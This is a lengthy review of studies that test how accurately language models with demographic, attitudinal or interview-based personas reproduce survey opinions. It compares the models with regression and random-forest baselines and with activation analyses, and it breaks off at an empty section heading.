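Models underweighted race and religion the most. They kept race 9.5 percentage points less often than race had the larger real tilt, and religion 5 points less often. They kept gender 12.5 points more often than it had the larger tilt. Among individual identities, GPT-4o-mini kept Black, Hispanic, Asian, Jewish and atheist 19 to 23 points too rarely, and white 16 points too often.

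Random choice would produce much of this pattern. A model that chose at random would keep each fact about half the time, which is too rarely for facts with large real tilts and too often for facts with small ones. It would keep "white" too often, for example, because white Americans are the majority, so their answers can't be very far from the population's. But random choice doesn't explain the whole pattern. When the researchers compared only the simulated tilts, without human data, the pair resembled race in 39% of race's comparisons with other facts. The equivalent figures were 35% for religion and 63% for age. Random choice would have given about 50% for each.

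Post-training does not seem to be the reason models underweight race. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, race was already 10.8 points below its real importance, and the gap changed by less than a point in the post-trained version. Mistral-7B showed the same pattern with a smaller gap. The loss of variety in simulated answers does come largely from post-training, so the two problems must have partly separate causes. This comparison covers only two families of small models, because researchers can't get the base versions of the commercial models.

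### Mistakes about single facts

The failure to combine facts is striking, but it accounts for almost none of the error in the estimates. Rennard and Xypolopoulos showed this by doing the addition themselves, with the model's tilts and then with the real ones:

| Estimate for groups described by two facts | Average distance from the survey |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini's answer for the pair | 23.8% |
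| GPT-4o-mini's single-fact answers, combined by addition | 24.7% |
| Real single-fact answers, combined by addition | 6.2% |

Correctly adding GPT-4o-mini's own tilts made the estimates slightly worse, but using real respondents' tilts instead brought the error below the 12% by which two random halves of the same real group differ. Some of this low error comes from reusing the same people, since high-earning Republicans are also counted among high earners and among Republicans. With separate respondents for the single facts and the pairs, the error was 10.6%, still below the 13.4% expected from sampling noise.

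Teaching GPT-4o-mini to combine facts would therefore not help until its estimates for each fact also improved. If those estimates were right, ignoring one fact would add an error of roughly the size of that fact's tilt, which averages 4% to 9%. That is much smaller than the present error, but large enough to erase what makes a small group different.

On the same surveys, GPT-5.5's error was 34% to 38% lower than GPT-4o-mini's, but it relied on a single fact just as often. This shows that a model can estimate groups' opinions more accurately without getting better at combining those estimates.

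Some of the measured error comes from refusals rather than wrong beliefs about opinion. GPT-4o-mini overestimated how many people would refuse to answer, and ignoring refusals lowers its error for single facts from 21.2% to 16.8%. The surveys are also several years old, and the prompts didn't give a date, so a model may have described more recent opinion correctly and been scored as wrong. Even so, 16.8% is about twice what sampling noise would produce.

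After allowing for sampling noise, the models were no worse at simulating unusual combinations, such as Republican atheists, than common ones. The raw error for Republican atheists was high, at 27.7%, but about ten points of that came from the small number of real Republican atheists in the surveys. Avoiding unusual personas therefore doesn't make a simulation reliable.

### A country name against a full profile

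The Pew test combines at most three facts, while many personas contain a dozen or more. Wang's European experiment used up to 20, including household income, education, party and left-right position, for 685 people in each of 30 countries. Wang asked two small models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, 42 questions about each person. For each question, Wang correlated the 30 simulated country averages with the real ones.

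Adding the country's name had raised Qwen's median correlation from −0.03 to 0.52. The name alone also gave 0.52, so the demographics had contributed nothing to the ranking of countries. The full profile gave 0.44. Adding either the political or the socioeconomic facts to a profile of age, gender, year of birth and country lowered the correlation by more than Wang's estimate of the noise between identical runs. Household income alone accounted for nearly all of the drop from the socioeconomic facts.

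Wang then gave every respondent the name of a wrong country and left the rest of the full profile unchanged. A Dutch respondent's profile might now begin "I live in Spain", for instance. The table shows the results for the 29 questions whose number scales run in the same direction as the wording:

| Country in the profile | Median correlation with respondents' own countries |
|---|---|
| Correct name | 0.56 |
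| No name | 0.40 |
| Wrong name | 0.34 |

The correlation was 0.40 without the country's name because the other facts, such as the names of school qualifications, hint at the country. A simple classifier could identify the country from those facts 29% of the time, compared with 3% by guessing. Giving the wrong country name produced worse results than giving none, so Qwen must have used the name.

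But when the profiles named the wrong country, the simulated averages followed the named countries hardly any better than they followed the respondents' real countries. If the name alone had determined the answers, profiles relabelled as Spanish should have matched real Spaniards' answers about as closely as correctly labelled profiles did. Wang describes the label as a country-level assumption that "respondent detail does not revise", but this result suggests that the detail did affect the averages somewhat, even though it didn't make them more accurate.

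It is also unclear how much Qwen's results reflect knowledge of the countries. Averaging the survey results of a country's neighbours, a far simpler method, ranked the countries about as well (median correlation 0.55). Its typical error was less than a third of Qwen's, and it was more accurate on 41 of the 42 questions. Qwen's averages were too high in all 30 countries, by 0.36 to 1.40 points on the survey's scales. Correlation does not measure this kind of shift, so it makes the simulation look better than it is.

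### Individuals within a country

Among people in the same country, Wang found a median correlation of at most 0.028 between simulated and real answers. A regression fitted to the survey, using age, gender, education, income and left-right position, reached 0.21. These facts predict answers only weakly, and the language models captured almost none of that predictive power.

The simulated people's answers had a little under 60% of the human standard deviation. Wang reran the same simulation and found that 95% of the variation within countries was random differences between runs, so two simulated Norwegians gave different answers mostly by chance and hardly at all because one was older or richer. Naming the ends of the answer scale in words raised the correlation within countries from 0.010 to 0.079, so misread scales explain part of the failure, but not most of it.

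Chen and colleagues found the opposite, over-determination, in which a persona's traits explained far too much of the simulated variation. Wang's models are smaller and gave answers one at a time with some randomness, which may explain the difference. The two studies agree on accuracy for individuals. Chen and colleagues also compared their language models with logistic regression and a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees, and the language models at best matched them.

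A long profile may also weaken the effect of each fact in it. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much changing one trait shifts a model's preference between two answers, first with the trait alone in the prompt and then with it inside a long profile. In base models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the trait kept only 2% to 10% of its effect inside the profile. They caution that effects this small are sensitive to rounding in the computer's arithmetic, and that the drop might come from the length of the prompt rather than the other facts in it.

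In a separate test on American survey questions, Zhou and colleagues checked whether models could at least predict the direction of a difference between two groups. The models were correct 57% to 70% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and two halves of the human sample agreed 95% of the time. The prompts in that test were short, so long profiles are not the only reason that demographic facts fail to help.

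### Looking inside the model

All of this evidence comes from a model's answers. A model might have accurate information about groups but fail to use it when answering, and its answers would then look the same as if it had no information.

In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) tested this on Mistral-7B, a small open base model, using 169 groups that each combine two facts, such as Asian and Hindu, or aged 18 to 29 and Democrat. For each pair of groups described by the same kinds of facts, Robbani calculated the distance between their real answers, averaged over up to 300 Pew survey questions. Robbani then gave Mistral-7B a description of each group, recorded the model's activations (the numbers it calculates while processing the text), and used them to calculate a second set of distances between the same groups. If groups with similar opinions also have similar activations, the two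 sets of distances will correlate.

Robbani measured the activations at 1,089 places in the model. Most of these are attention heads, small components that carry information from one word to another. With so many places to choose from, the best will score well partly by luck, so Robbani chose heads using some of the groups or prompts and scored them on others. The middle column below gives those scores. The right-hand column gives the effect of replacing the whole identity in the prompt, as a percentage of the model's error.

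| Facts in the description | Correlation of internal and real differences | Effect of swapping the identity |
|---|---|---|
| Age and party | 0.59–0.63 | 2.6% |
| Education and income | 0.58–0.63 | 1.0% |
| Religion and party | 0.50–0.52 | 1.6% |
| Race and party | 0.41–0.52 | 3.6% |
| Race and ideology | 0.30–0.41 | 9.2% |
| Race and religion | 0.21–0.32 | 1.2% |

The internal differences follow the real ones fairly well for age, education and income, and poorly for race and religion. Similar wording explains part of this. "Aged 30 to 49" and "aged 50 to 64" are similar phrases that describe people with similar opinions, so a model could reproduce the pattern from the wording alone. After Robbani controlled for similar wording, one attention head still showed a clear correlation for five of the six kinds of group, all except race and religion.

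The answers, however, hardly depended on the identity in the prompt. Robbani measured how much closer the predictions came to a group's real answers when the prompt described that group instead of another. On the main set of questions, describing the right group reduced the prediction error by less than 2%. The percentages in the table come from another set of questions and average 3.2%. They were slightly higher, at 3.9%, in the post-trained version of Mistral-7B.

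These percentages make the model look less responsive than it is. Most of its error is unrelated to differences between groups, so even a model that reproduced every difference perfectly would reduce its error by much less than 100%. Comparing the movement with the real difference between the groups would be fairer. In one example from Robbani, two age groups were 11 points apart in the survey, and the swap moved the prediction by 1.7 points. That is about 15% of the real gap, which is still poor but higher than 2%.

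### Whether the internal information is usable

Robbani also tested whether the internal differences cause differences in the answers. While Mistral-7B was processing one group's description, Robbani replaced some of its activations with those from another group's description, then checked whether the answer moved towards the second group's real opinions. When all 32 attention heads in one layer were replaced, only the groups defined by race and ideology showed an effect that remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and it was about 42% as large as the effect of swapping the whole identity. These groups had one of the weaker internal patterns. Groups defined by education and income had one of the strongest but showed no reliable effect.

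A model may therefore have an accurate internal pattern without using it. Six kinds of group are too few to establish how a pattern's accuracy generally relates to whether the model uses it, and replacing activations in one layer could miss information that the model stores across several layers.

Robbani's results are also evidence that Mistral-7B lacks good information about groups, rather than having it and failing to express it. Robbani trained a regression to predict a group's real answers from the model's activations. For groups defined by age and party, its average error was 0.211 steps on the answer scale, compared with 0.300 for the model's own answers. But a method that ignored the group and averaged all the other groups' real answers to the same question had an error of 0.133. The regression had learned more about the questions than about the groups. Its ranking of the groups by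 their answers to a single question had almost no correlation with the real ranking.

The internal pattern is an average over hundreds of questions. Mistral-7B's activations reflect that young Democrats and old Republicans tend to disagree, but contain little about how far apart they are on any one issue. The pattern also weakened when Robbani added a survey question to the prompt. For education and income, the correlation fell from 0.67 to 0.10, so much of the information had faded by the point where the model would use it to answer.

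Similar internal patterns appeared in Qwen3-8B and in two versions of it that other researchers had trained further to simulate people. That training barely changed the patterns or the answers. But Robbani replaced activations only in Mistral-7B and read all the answers from letter probabilities, so larger models that answer in words may behave differently.

Larger models do have a related problem, in that their activations for different personas become more similar as the descriptions grow. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters, the average distance between personas' activations fell by 59%, from 14.4 with only age and gender to 5.9 with the fullest descriptions. Rewording the personas or making them longer without adding facts didn't explain the drop. Base models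 showed a smaller drop, about 35% for the same size of Qwen, so post-training seems to make the problem worse.

Unlike Robbani's correlations, these distances have no human benchmark, so they don't show how far apart the personas should be. In other tests, Bhattacharyya and colleagues did compare simulated and real disagreement between groups, and found weak or negative correlations. But they had selected pairs of groups that disagreed strongly, which narrows the range of real differences and tends to weaken a correlation even when the simulation is good.

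### An error that every group shares

The Pew, European and Mistral-7B experiments all show signs of a large error that depends little on which group a model is describing. In the Pew study, the error for a pair of demographic facts closely resembled the error for a randomly chosen third fact (median cosine similarity 0.84), because both included the model's mistake about the average American. Qwen's averages were too high in every European country. Mistral-7B's answers were less than half as accurate as an average of other groups' real answers. Wrong beliefs are therefore a major cause of unrealistic simulations, and many of them concern how a whole population answers a question.

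A shared error of this kind could easily make the answers nearly unanimous, even if the model's adjustments for each group were exactly right. None of the three studies tested this directly, and the answers in the Pew study were, if anything, too spread out.

The evidence that models ignore some facts is also strong, but the studies disagree about how much a model responds to a description. Robbani found that Mistral-7B's answers hardly depended on the description. Rennard and Xypolopoulos found that most single facts changed the answers too much. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, simulated groups differed from each other by 19% to 23% on average, while the real groups differed by 7% to 15%.

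Differences in method may explain much of this conflict. Robbani counted only movement towards the right answer, so a model that moved a long way in useless directions would score close to zero. Rennard and Xypolopoulos counted movement in any direction, including random variation. When they repeated the same request to GPT-4o-mini, its answers changed by about 12% on average. Applying both measures to the same model and questions would show how much disagreement remains.

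The studies also report different results for political facts. In the Pew study, party was the only fact that models were more likely to keep when it mattered more. Race and ideology together produced the largest response in Mistral-7B. Bhattacharyya and colleagues list political identity among the facts that most often make a simulation worse when combined with others. They tested moral dilemmas and website ratings as well as political opinions, and political identity may improve a simulation of views on taxes but worsen one of website ratings.

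In Wang's simulations, Qwen could copy an answer stated in the persona but could hardly infer one from age, income and education. An early version of the personas accidentally included the answers to seven of the survey questions, such as how many people the respondent could discuss personal matters with. On that question, the correlation between simulated and real answers across all respondents was 0.85. It fell to 0.04 after Wang removed the detail.

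## Which added facts improve the simulated opinions

Most facts researchers add to a persona reveal less about a person's opinion than the survey answers Wang accidentally included, but they may still reveal more than age, income and education. Someone's party, general values or past answers on other subjects may hint at what they think about climate change, and an earlier opinion about climate change may almost reveal the answer. To find out which facts help, researchers ask the same question while varying the facts in the persona.

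### Twenty-five facts and ten topics

Miranda and Balbi (2025), in *Simulating Public Opinion*, made this comparison with the 2020 American National Election Studies. They sorted 25 facts about each respondent into three sets:

- Demographic (nine facts): race, age, gender, family income, education, occupation, living in a city or the country, number of children, and having health insurance
- Attitudinal (seven facts): party, ideology, interest in politics, trust in the media, the importance of religion, the need for scientific experts, and whether childhood vaccines cause autism
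- Moral (nine facts): the most valuable trait in a child, the death penalty, two questions about immigration, and five about discrimination and racism

Miranda and Balbi then had Google's Gemma 3 12B answer questions on ten topics as each respondent, using each set alone and in every combination. They repeated the work with Alibaba's Qwen2.5 14B. Every question had three possible answers. For example, the possible answers to how much climate change is affecting severe weather or temperatures in the United States were "not at all", "a little" and "a lot".

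They scored predictions about individuals with F1, which combines two shares for each answer option. Precision is the share of people predicted to give an answer who really gave it. Recall is the share of people who gave the answer whom the model identified. Suppose Gemma predicts "not at all" for 100 people and is right about 60 of them, while 120 people in the survey gave that answer. Precision is 60%, recall is 50%, and F1 is

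> 2 × 0.6 × 0.5 / (0.6 + 0.5) = 0.55

The score for a whole question averages the options, apparently in proportion to how common they are. A perfect score is 1.

For the population, Miranda and Balbi used the Jensen–Shannon distance, which compares two distributions, P and Q, with the midpoint between them, M:

> distance = √( ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M) )

The distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no answers in common. If the real public divides 73% to 27%, a simulated public that divides 87% to 13% is at a distance of 0.15, and one that unanimously gives the majority answer is at 0.39. The distance is the square root of the divergence that Chen and colleagues report, so its values are larger except at 0 and 1.

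| Source of the answers on climate change | F1 | Distance from the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice among the three options | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| The commonest answer for everyone | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| Gemma, one fact from each set | 0.59 | 0.21 |
| Gemma, all attitudinal and moral facts | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| Gemma, its own choice of demographic and attitudinal facts | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| Random forest, with the best facts for each score | 0.72 | 0.12 |

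When Gemma had to use every fact it was given, the attitudinal and moral sets together gave its best results on climate change by both measures. The combination with the closest distribution included the seven attitudinal facts on all ten topics, and on eight topics it contained only those facts. All 25 facts together never gave the closest distribution. Miranda and Balbi identified the best combinations after seeing the scores, so a researcher who had to choose in advance should expect somewhat worse results.

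### A trained model with the same facts

Adding attitudes improved Gemma's simulated opinions. The random forest results show that the limited information in demographics is only part of the reason Gemma did worse without attitudes. Miranda and Balbi trained a separate forest for each question and set of facts. Each forest learned from two-thirds of the respondents and predicted the answers of the rest, and they rotated the groups until they had a prediction for everyone.

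With the nine demographic facts alone, the forest's distribution of opinion on climate change was closer to the survey than Gemma's by 0.24. Miranda and Balbi report this result only as a difference between the two methods. But the forest's smallest distance on climate change with any set of facts was 0.12, so Gemma's distance with demographics alone must have been at least about 0.36. The same reasoning gives a minimum for two other topics on which the forest was far ahead:

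| Topic | Forest's lead, demographics only | Gemma's distance, at least | Random choice | Commonest answer for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.51 |
| State of the economy | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.59 |
| Gun rules | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.53 |

On all three topics, Gemma's simulated public was further from the real one than random choice among the options would have been. On guns, it was even further than if everyone had given the most common answer, which means that many simulated people must have chosen options that only a minority of Americans chose.

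Gemma and the forest had the same facts about the same people, so missing information alone is unlikely to explain why Gemma did worse. The forest was also trained on other respondents' answers to the question it was predicting, so it could learn how popular each answer was and how answers varied with age, income and the other facts. Gemma had to rely on its training text for both.

On climate change, much of the forest's lead might come from having data on how popular each answer was. A forest with weak predictors also tends to pick up chance patterns in its training data, which can make it predict more minority answers without assigning them to the right people. The gun question is stronger evidence that Gemma used the facts badly. On that question, the forest also predicted individuals much better, with an F1 0.33 higher than Gemma's, and its predictions were more closely associated with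 the real answers, by 0.22 on Cramér's V, which runs from 0 to 1. The demographic facts therefore contained information about gun opinion that Gemma did not use. A researcher could add the national percentages to Gemma's prompt to find out how much of the gap comes from not having them.

Gemma did almost as well as the forest once the persona included attitudes. When each method used the facts that worked best for it, the forest's F1 on climate change was only 0.02 higher, and Gemma's distribution of answers was closer to the survey on six of the ten topics. Miranda and Balbi suggest that Gemma learned the population's distribution of opinion from its training text. But that knowledge should have helped most when the persona contained few facts, and Gemma did badly in those cases. The forest is also a weak baseline for comparing distributions, because it gives each person their most likely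 answer, which leaves out minority opinions. Drawing answers at random from its estimated probabilities would probably have brought its totals much closer to the survey.

Larger language models also often fail to outperform trained models at predicting individuals' answers. On the General Social Survey, the best language model that Chen and colleagues tested got 58.9% of answers right, compared with 62.2% for a logistic regression using the same facts. On the World Values Survey, the best language model got 27.7% right, compared with 38.8% for a lookup table. Language models have done better in other comparisons. Fröhling and colleagues cite an earlier study by the same team in which language models with personas were competitive with a random forest in most settings.

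### Party and ideology

The attitudinal facts given to Gemma include party and ideology, which may account for much of the improvement on climate change. Miranda and Balbi did not test these two separately from the other five.

Facts about people's politics can help more with some questions than with others. Hu and Collier calculated how much of the variance in answers to American election survey questions they could explain with facts about the respondents, including their political attitudes. They could explain 61% for how much the president was to blame for poor economic conditions, but only 24% for whether gay couples should be allowed to adopt and 23% for how well people felt they understood politics. Even a simulator that used these facts perfectly would explain much less of the variance on the last two questions.

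*Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025) used language models to predict how members of the parliament voted. Giving a model each member's name and national party worked nearly as well as giving it every available attribute. When a model had the full profile, its written reasoning mentioned national party most often and rarely mentioned age or birthplace. However, members of the same parliamentary party usually vote together, so party should be less informative about ordinary citizens.

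Votes are much harder to predict without knowing a person's party. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Persona Simulation in Opinion Prediction with GPT-4.1* (2026), a logistic regression predicted Americans' votes with 64.8% accuracy, and GPT-4.1 did so with 61.0%. The regression relied most on facts such as household income, sexual orientation and gender, which suggests that it did not have party as an input. The researchers also simulated the 2024 presidential election in nine states with generated personas. In California, 98.2% of the personas voted Democratic and none voted Republican, while 38.5% of real voters chose Donald Trump.

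Adding party identification to simulated people who disagree too little can make them disagree too much. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026) asked simulated Americans how they felt about the two parties and whether they would follow a member of the other party on social media. With full personas, the gap between the parties' feelings was larger than in real surveys, and it changed only when the researchers removed party identification. When they removed all the statements they were testing, 46% of simulated Democrats and 22% of simulated Republicans would follow someone from the other party, compared with 33% and 20% of real ones. No version of the persona matched all three of the study's benchmarks.

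Telling a model a person's party nearly gives it the answer to a question about voting, and Miranda and Balbi argue that such strong predictors can hide how well a model simulates people. On climate change or refugees, the model still has to connect the party with the issue, so an improvement there is better evidence that it can simulate opinions.

### Values and typical beliefs

General values are less closely related to most survey questions than party is. *BeliefSim* (Borah, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether values and beliefs help a model predict which news claims a person will accept as true. It used two sets of human judgements, one in which 318 people each judged three rumours and another in which 409 people judged the same 100 claims. Seven language models predicted each person's judgements with no persona, with one demographic fact, with beliefs, or with both.

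A demographic fact alone made the predictions worse than using no persona. Combining demographics with beliefs gave the best results, raising accuracy from 56.8% without a persona to 65.6% on the rumours, and from 88.9% to 90.9% on the other claims. Nearly all of the improvement came from the beliefs, since adding the demographic fact to them contributed only 0.2 to 1.2 percentage points.

In the best version, Borah and colleagues gave each simulated person the beliefs most common in their demographic group. They took these from World Values Survey answers to questions about subjects such as morality, trust in science and satisfaction with life. A prompt for a woman might therefore describe how women most often answer, regardless of what she herself thinks. Borah and colleagues conclude that people's beliefs may predict more than their demographics, but this comparison can't establish that,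 because the beliefs in the prompts were derived entirely from demographics.

These typical beliefs contain no information about an individual beyond the demographic fact. They can help only by giving the model information about the group that it lacked or failed to use, or by changing how it approaches the task. The comparison between Gemma and the forest also showed room for improvement without new information about the person.

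Borah and colleagues also gave the model each person's actual judgements of two other claims. This worked better than demographics alone but worse than adding the group's typical beliefs. Two judgements are a small sample of someone's views and may have little to do with the claim the model is asked about.

The survey questions covered seven kinds of belief, and adding any one kind usually worked better than adding all seven. Questions about emotions and about morality helped most. But Borah and colleagues report results for the kind that turned out to be most accurate, so the improvement looks somewhat larger than a researcher who had to choose one kind in advance could expect.

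### Past answers and life stories

The strongest evidence for adding facts comes from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI voice interviewer talked with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on social issues. The participants also answered the core questions of the General Social Survey, and answered them again two weeks later. The current version of the study uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to predict each person's answers.

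| Source of the predicted answer | Accuracy on 150 questions |
|---|---|
| The sample's commonest answer | 59.3% |
| Claude, demographics | 60.4% |
| Claude, a short self-description | 59.7% |
| Claude, answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| Claude, interview transcript | 69.4% |
| Claude, interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

Demographics predicted people's answers barely more accurately than giving everyone the same answer. The participants' own short descriptions of their background and personality added nothing. Interviews and survey answers each raised accuracy by about nine percentage points, and together they closed about two-thirds of the gap between demographics and people's consistency in their own answers. According to Fröhling and colleagues, the demographic profile already included political ideology, along with age, gender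 and race, so the interviews must have added more than a political label.

These gains are unlikely to come from copying. Park and colleagues withheld the answer to each question that Claude had to predict, and dropped test questions that overlapped substantially with another survey question or with something in the interview. A gain this large after those exclusions is the best evidence that added facts can help a model infer an opinion it was not given.

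Park and colleagues also compared Claude with trained models. Boosted decision trees, which add up the predictions of many small trees, scored 72.6% using demographics and the other survey answers. Claude scored about three points lower with survey answers alone, though the trees had learned from other participants' answers to the question they were predicting. Claude matched the trees only when it also had the interviews.

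Another test helps distinguish whether a model's errors come from missing facts about each person or from missing knowledge of the public. Park and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, on other participants' answers to the same questions. It still reached only 62.2% with demographics, compared with 75.2% with interviews and survey answers. Demographics are therefore a poor basis for predicting individuals, even when a model has been trained on other people's answers. Miranda and Balbi's forest used demographics to reproduce the population's distribution of answers much better than Gemma did, but a model can do that without correctly predicting which person gives which answer.

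With demographics alone, the simulated answers also varied less than real people's answers. The interviews and survey answers together closed 57% of that gap. They did not improve predictions of how participants divided or risked real money in games, where the average error was 0.29, compared with 0.27 with demographics alone.

A few past opinions can be enough to help, or can do almost nothing. Borah and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Chuang and colleagues in which a single belief, such as a view on welfare, predicted a person's other opinions better than a whole demographic profile did. Hwang and colleagues had found consistent gains on their Pew questions from adding past opinions to demographics and ideology. But when Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, tried the same method on World Values Survey questions, the gains almost disappeared. They added the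 three most relevant past opinions of 400 Americans:

| Model | Demographics and ideology | With three past opinions |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-air | 25.5% | 25.1% |
| GPT-4o | 32.3% | 33.1% |
| Doubao-1.5-pro | 30.8% | 31.5% |

A different prompt that used only continent, type of area and education was more accurate than either version for GLM-4-air (27.0%) and GPT-4o (37.0%). Liu and colleagues raised accuracy further, to between 34% and 47%, by having the models reason in several steps about the stress a person might be under and their likely Myers–Briggs personality type. The models inferred both from the demographics, so they received no new facts. The method changed too many things at once to show which step helped, but the improvement is further evidence that models do not fully use the facts they are given.

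### Opinions about the same issue

Facts closely related to the survey question should improve the simulated opinions most, but that improvement is also the least impressive. The three covariates in Lee and colleagues' global warming experiment are of this kind, since they all concern global warming.

Fröhling and colleagues compared six ways of choosing five facts for each question. These included taking the facts most correlated with the answer, taking facts from the questions with the most similar wording, and asking the language model which facts would help most. The questions came from the general social surveys and World Values Surveys of the United States and Germany. From each survey, the researchers took ten questions on which people largely agreed and ten on which they were most divided. Six open models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, answered each question using personas made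 of the five chosen facts.

Choosing the added facts by correlation worked best. Asking the model to choose them worked less well, and its choices varied between runs. Even Llama 3.3 70B, the most consistent of the six models, made its most frequent choice in only 58% of runs on average, though the figure was above 80% for some questions. A model may therefore be able to use a relevant fact that it can't reliably identify in advance.

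A researcher can calculate the correlations only from a survey that already contains answers to the question or to a similar one, so the method makes most sense for updating an old survey or extending it to new people.

The chosen facts may also have nearly restated the test question. Fröhling and colleagues removed direct duplicates and kept the 20 test questions out of the personas, but they left in closely related questions. One test question was whether Germans would object to neighbours of a different race. The World Values Survey also asks about immigrants or foreign workers as neighbours, and a persona could include that answer. Near-restatements probably do not explain the whole advantage, because choosing the most similarly worded questions should have found more of them, yet it worked less well than choosing by correlation.

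In Miranda and Balbi's results, the improvements on refugees and climate change do not depend on facts that nearly restate the question, although they may depend on party and ideology. Their moral set contains two opinions close to the question about admitting refugees, one on ending birthright citizenship and one on deporting children. Gemma did best on that question with the attitudinal set, which contains neither. With that set, the distance from the survey was 0.11, compared with 0.37 with one fact from each set. As for climate change, none of the 25 facts mentions the climate.

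### Where people disagree

Fröhling and colleagues expected personas to help most on questions that divide people, because a model needs some basis for giving different people different answers. As expected, the simulated distributions with personas were closer to the survey on divisive questions than on questions with broad agreement, however the researchers chose the facts. The distributions were closer on questions with broad agreement when the model had no personas.

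Part of this pattern may come from the error measure, which was again the Jensen–Shannon distance. If the real public divides 95% to 5% and the simulation leaves out the minority, the distance is 0.16. If the public divides evenly and the simulation gives 55% to 45%, the error is also five percentage points, but the distance is only 0.04. Because the distance is so much larger when a small minority is missing, personas can look worse on questions with broad agreement even when they assign the wrong answer to the same number of people.

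A simulation that contains only the most common answer has a distance of 0.56 when the public divides evenly, so a persona can improve the result much more on a divided question than on a settled one. Researchers can use the finding to decide where to add facts, but it doesn't prove that a model understands divided questions better.

### Extra details that made simulations worse

Adding more facts to a persona can also make the simulated opinions less accurate. On gay marriage, Gemma's answers were at a distance of 0.10 from the survey when it used one fact from each of Miranda and Balbi's three sets. When it had to use every fact in a set, its best distance was 0.19, and its F1 fell slightly. Gemma had selected the three facts itself, so the extra facts may have reduced the influence of the most useful ones on its answers.

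Letting Gemma choose which facts to use helped on several other topics. On income inequality, its best distance fell from 0.10 to 0.02, but on government help with health insurance, it rose from 0.06 to 0.17. Miranda and Balbi suspect that Gemma had left out whether the person had health insurance, a demographic fact that bears directly on the question.

Irrelevant facts can lower performance even on tasks with objective answers. Fröhling and colleagues cite experiments by Luz de Araujo and colleagues in which adding details such as a name or a favourite colour reduced performance on some of these tasks by up to 30 percentage points.

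The source of the added details also matters. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) simulated American presidential elections with personas in which a language model had invented some of the details. The more the model invented, the further the simulated results moved from the real ones and towards the Democrats. In one experiment on the 2024 election, Llama 3.1 70B both generated the personas and simulated the voters, and the most detailed personas gave every state to the Democratic candidate. Invented details come from the model's assumptions about people, so they add no information about the voters.

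## When added facts determine the answer too strongly

Relevant facts in a persona can lead a model to answer differently for different people. But real people who share those facts still disagree, so a simulation that avoids near-unanimous answers can still be unrealistic if its answers follow the facts too closely. Suchecki and Florès compared simulated Europeans with the real people they represented and found that the persona accounted for 2.4 to 3.2 times as much variation in the simulated answers as in the real ones.

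### One simulated person for each real one

The study took 500 respondents from each of 28 countries in the European Social Survey and built a persona for each from 31 recorded facts. Of these facts, 21 were values, such as how much the person cares about nature and about following rules. The personas left out party and ideology. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini then answered 15 attitude questions as each of the 14,000 people, one question at a time and with no memory of earlier answers.

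Suchecki and Florès then predicted each model's answers from the 31 facts, as they had done for the real answers. R² alone can mislead here, because a persona can explain a large fraction of a very small amount of variation. They therefore also put the explained part in units of human variance:

> variation the persona accounts for = R² × (variance of simulated answers / variance of human answers)

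For GPT-5-mini, the average R² was 0.731, but its answers had only 0.615 times the variance of human answers. The variance explained by the persona was 0.468 times the human variance, calculated for each question and then averaged.

For comparison, the table also includes a perfect sampler, which draws the answer of a random real person with the same 31 facts, and a perfect averager, which gives the average answer of all such people. Their figures are derived from the human figures.

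| Source of the answers | Explained by the persona | Left over | Correlation with the matched person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 0.192 | 0.808 | – |
| Perfect sampler | 0.192 | 0.808 | 0.19 |
| Perfect averager | 0.192 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.617 | 0.255 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.468 | 0.147 | 0.26 |

Both models lost most of the left-over variation, so neither resembles the sampler. They also greatly enlarged the explained part, which simple averaging would not do.

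The perfect sampler would correlate with the matched person even less than the 0.28 observed here, because two real people with the same persona agree only weakly. A low score is therefore no evidence against a simulation meant to represent a population, but it does count against one meant to predict individuals, since a regression trained on other respondents' answers reached 0.44 with the same facts.

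Given the same personas, a model can produce answers that vary too much on one question and too little on another. On some questions, the persona alone produced more variation than real people's answers show in total. For example, when real Europeans were asked whether obedience is among the most important values for children to learn, the persona explained 0.228 of the total variation in their answers. In both models, it produced about 1.22 times that total. On interest in politics, the persona accounted for only 0.100 in Gemini and 0.054 in GPT-5-mini, compared with 0.208 in people, because most of the simulated Europeans said they were "quite interested".

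### Whether noise explains the gap

Measurement error in human answers, which no persona can predict, may make people's attitudes look less predictable than they are. Suchecki and Florès found that if half the variation in human answers were noise, the persona would explain about 38% of the rest. The equivalent figure for GPT-5-mini, corrected for run-to-run noise, is 88%. To close the gap on a typical question, more than three-quarters of the variation in human answers would have to be noise.

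Perhaps the missing variation would come back if the model answered more than once. Suchecki and Florès put the 15 questions to GPT-5-mini three times for each of 1,000 personas. It gave the same answer in 70.5% of pairs of runs, and the variance between runs was 0.098 in human units. That is 12% of the 0.808 that real people's personas leave unexplained. (Gemini was not part of this test, because its temperature was 0.)

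Random variation of the right size could fill the gap on a single question, since a perfect sampler's answers would also change from run to run. But if a model draws each answer separately, the noise in one answer is unrelated to the noise in the next. A real person who trusts strangers more than you'd expect from their persona probably also thinks strangers are fair. Wang's simulations of the same survey had plenty of noise (95% of the variation within countries), but they contained almost no information about the individuals.

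### Five dimensions instead of ten

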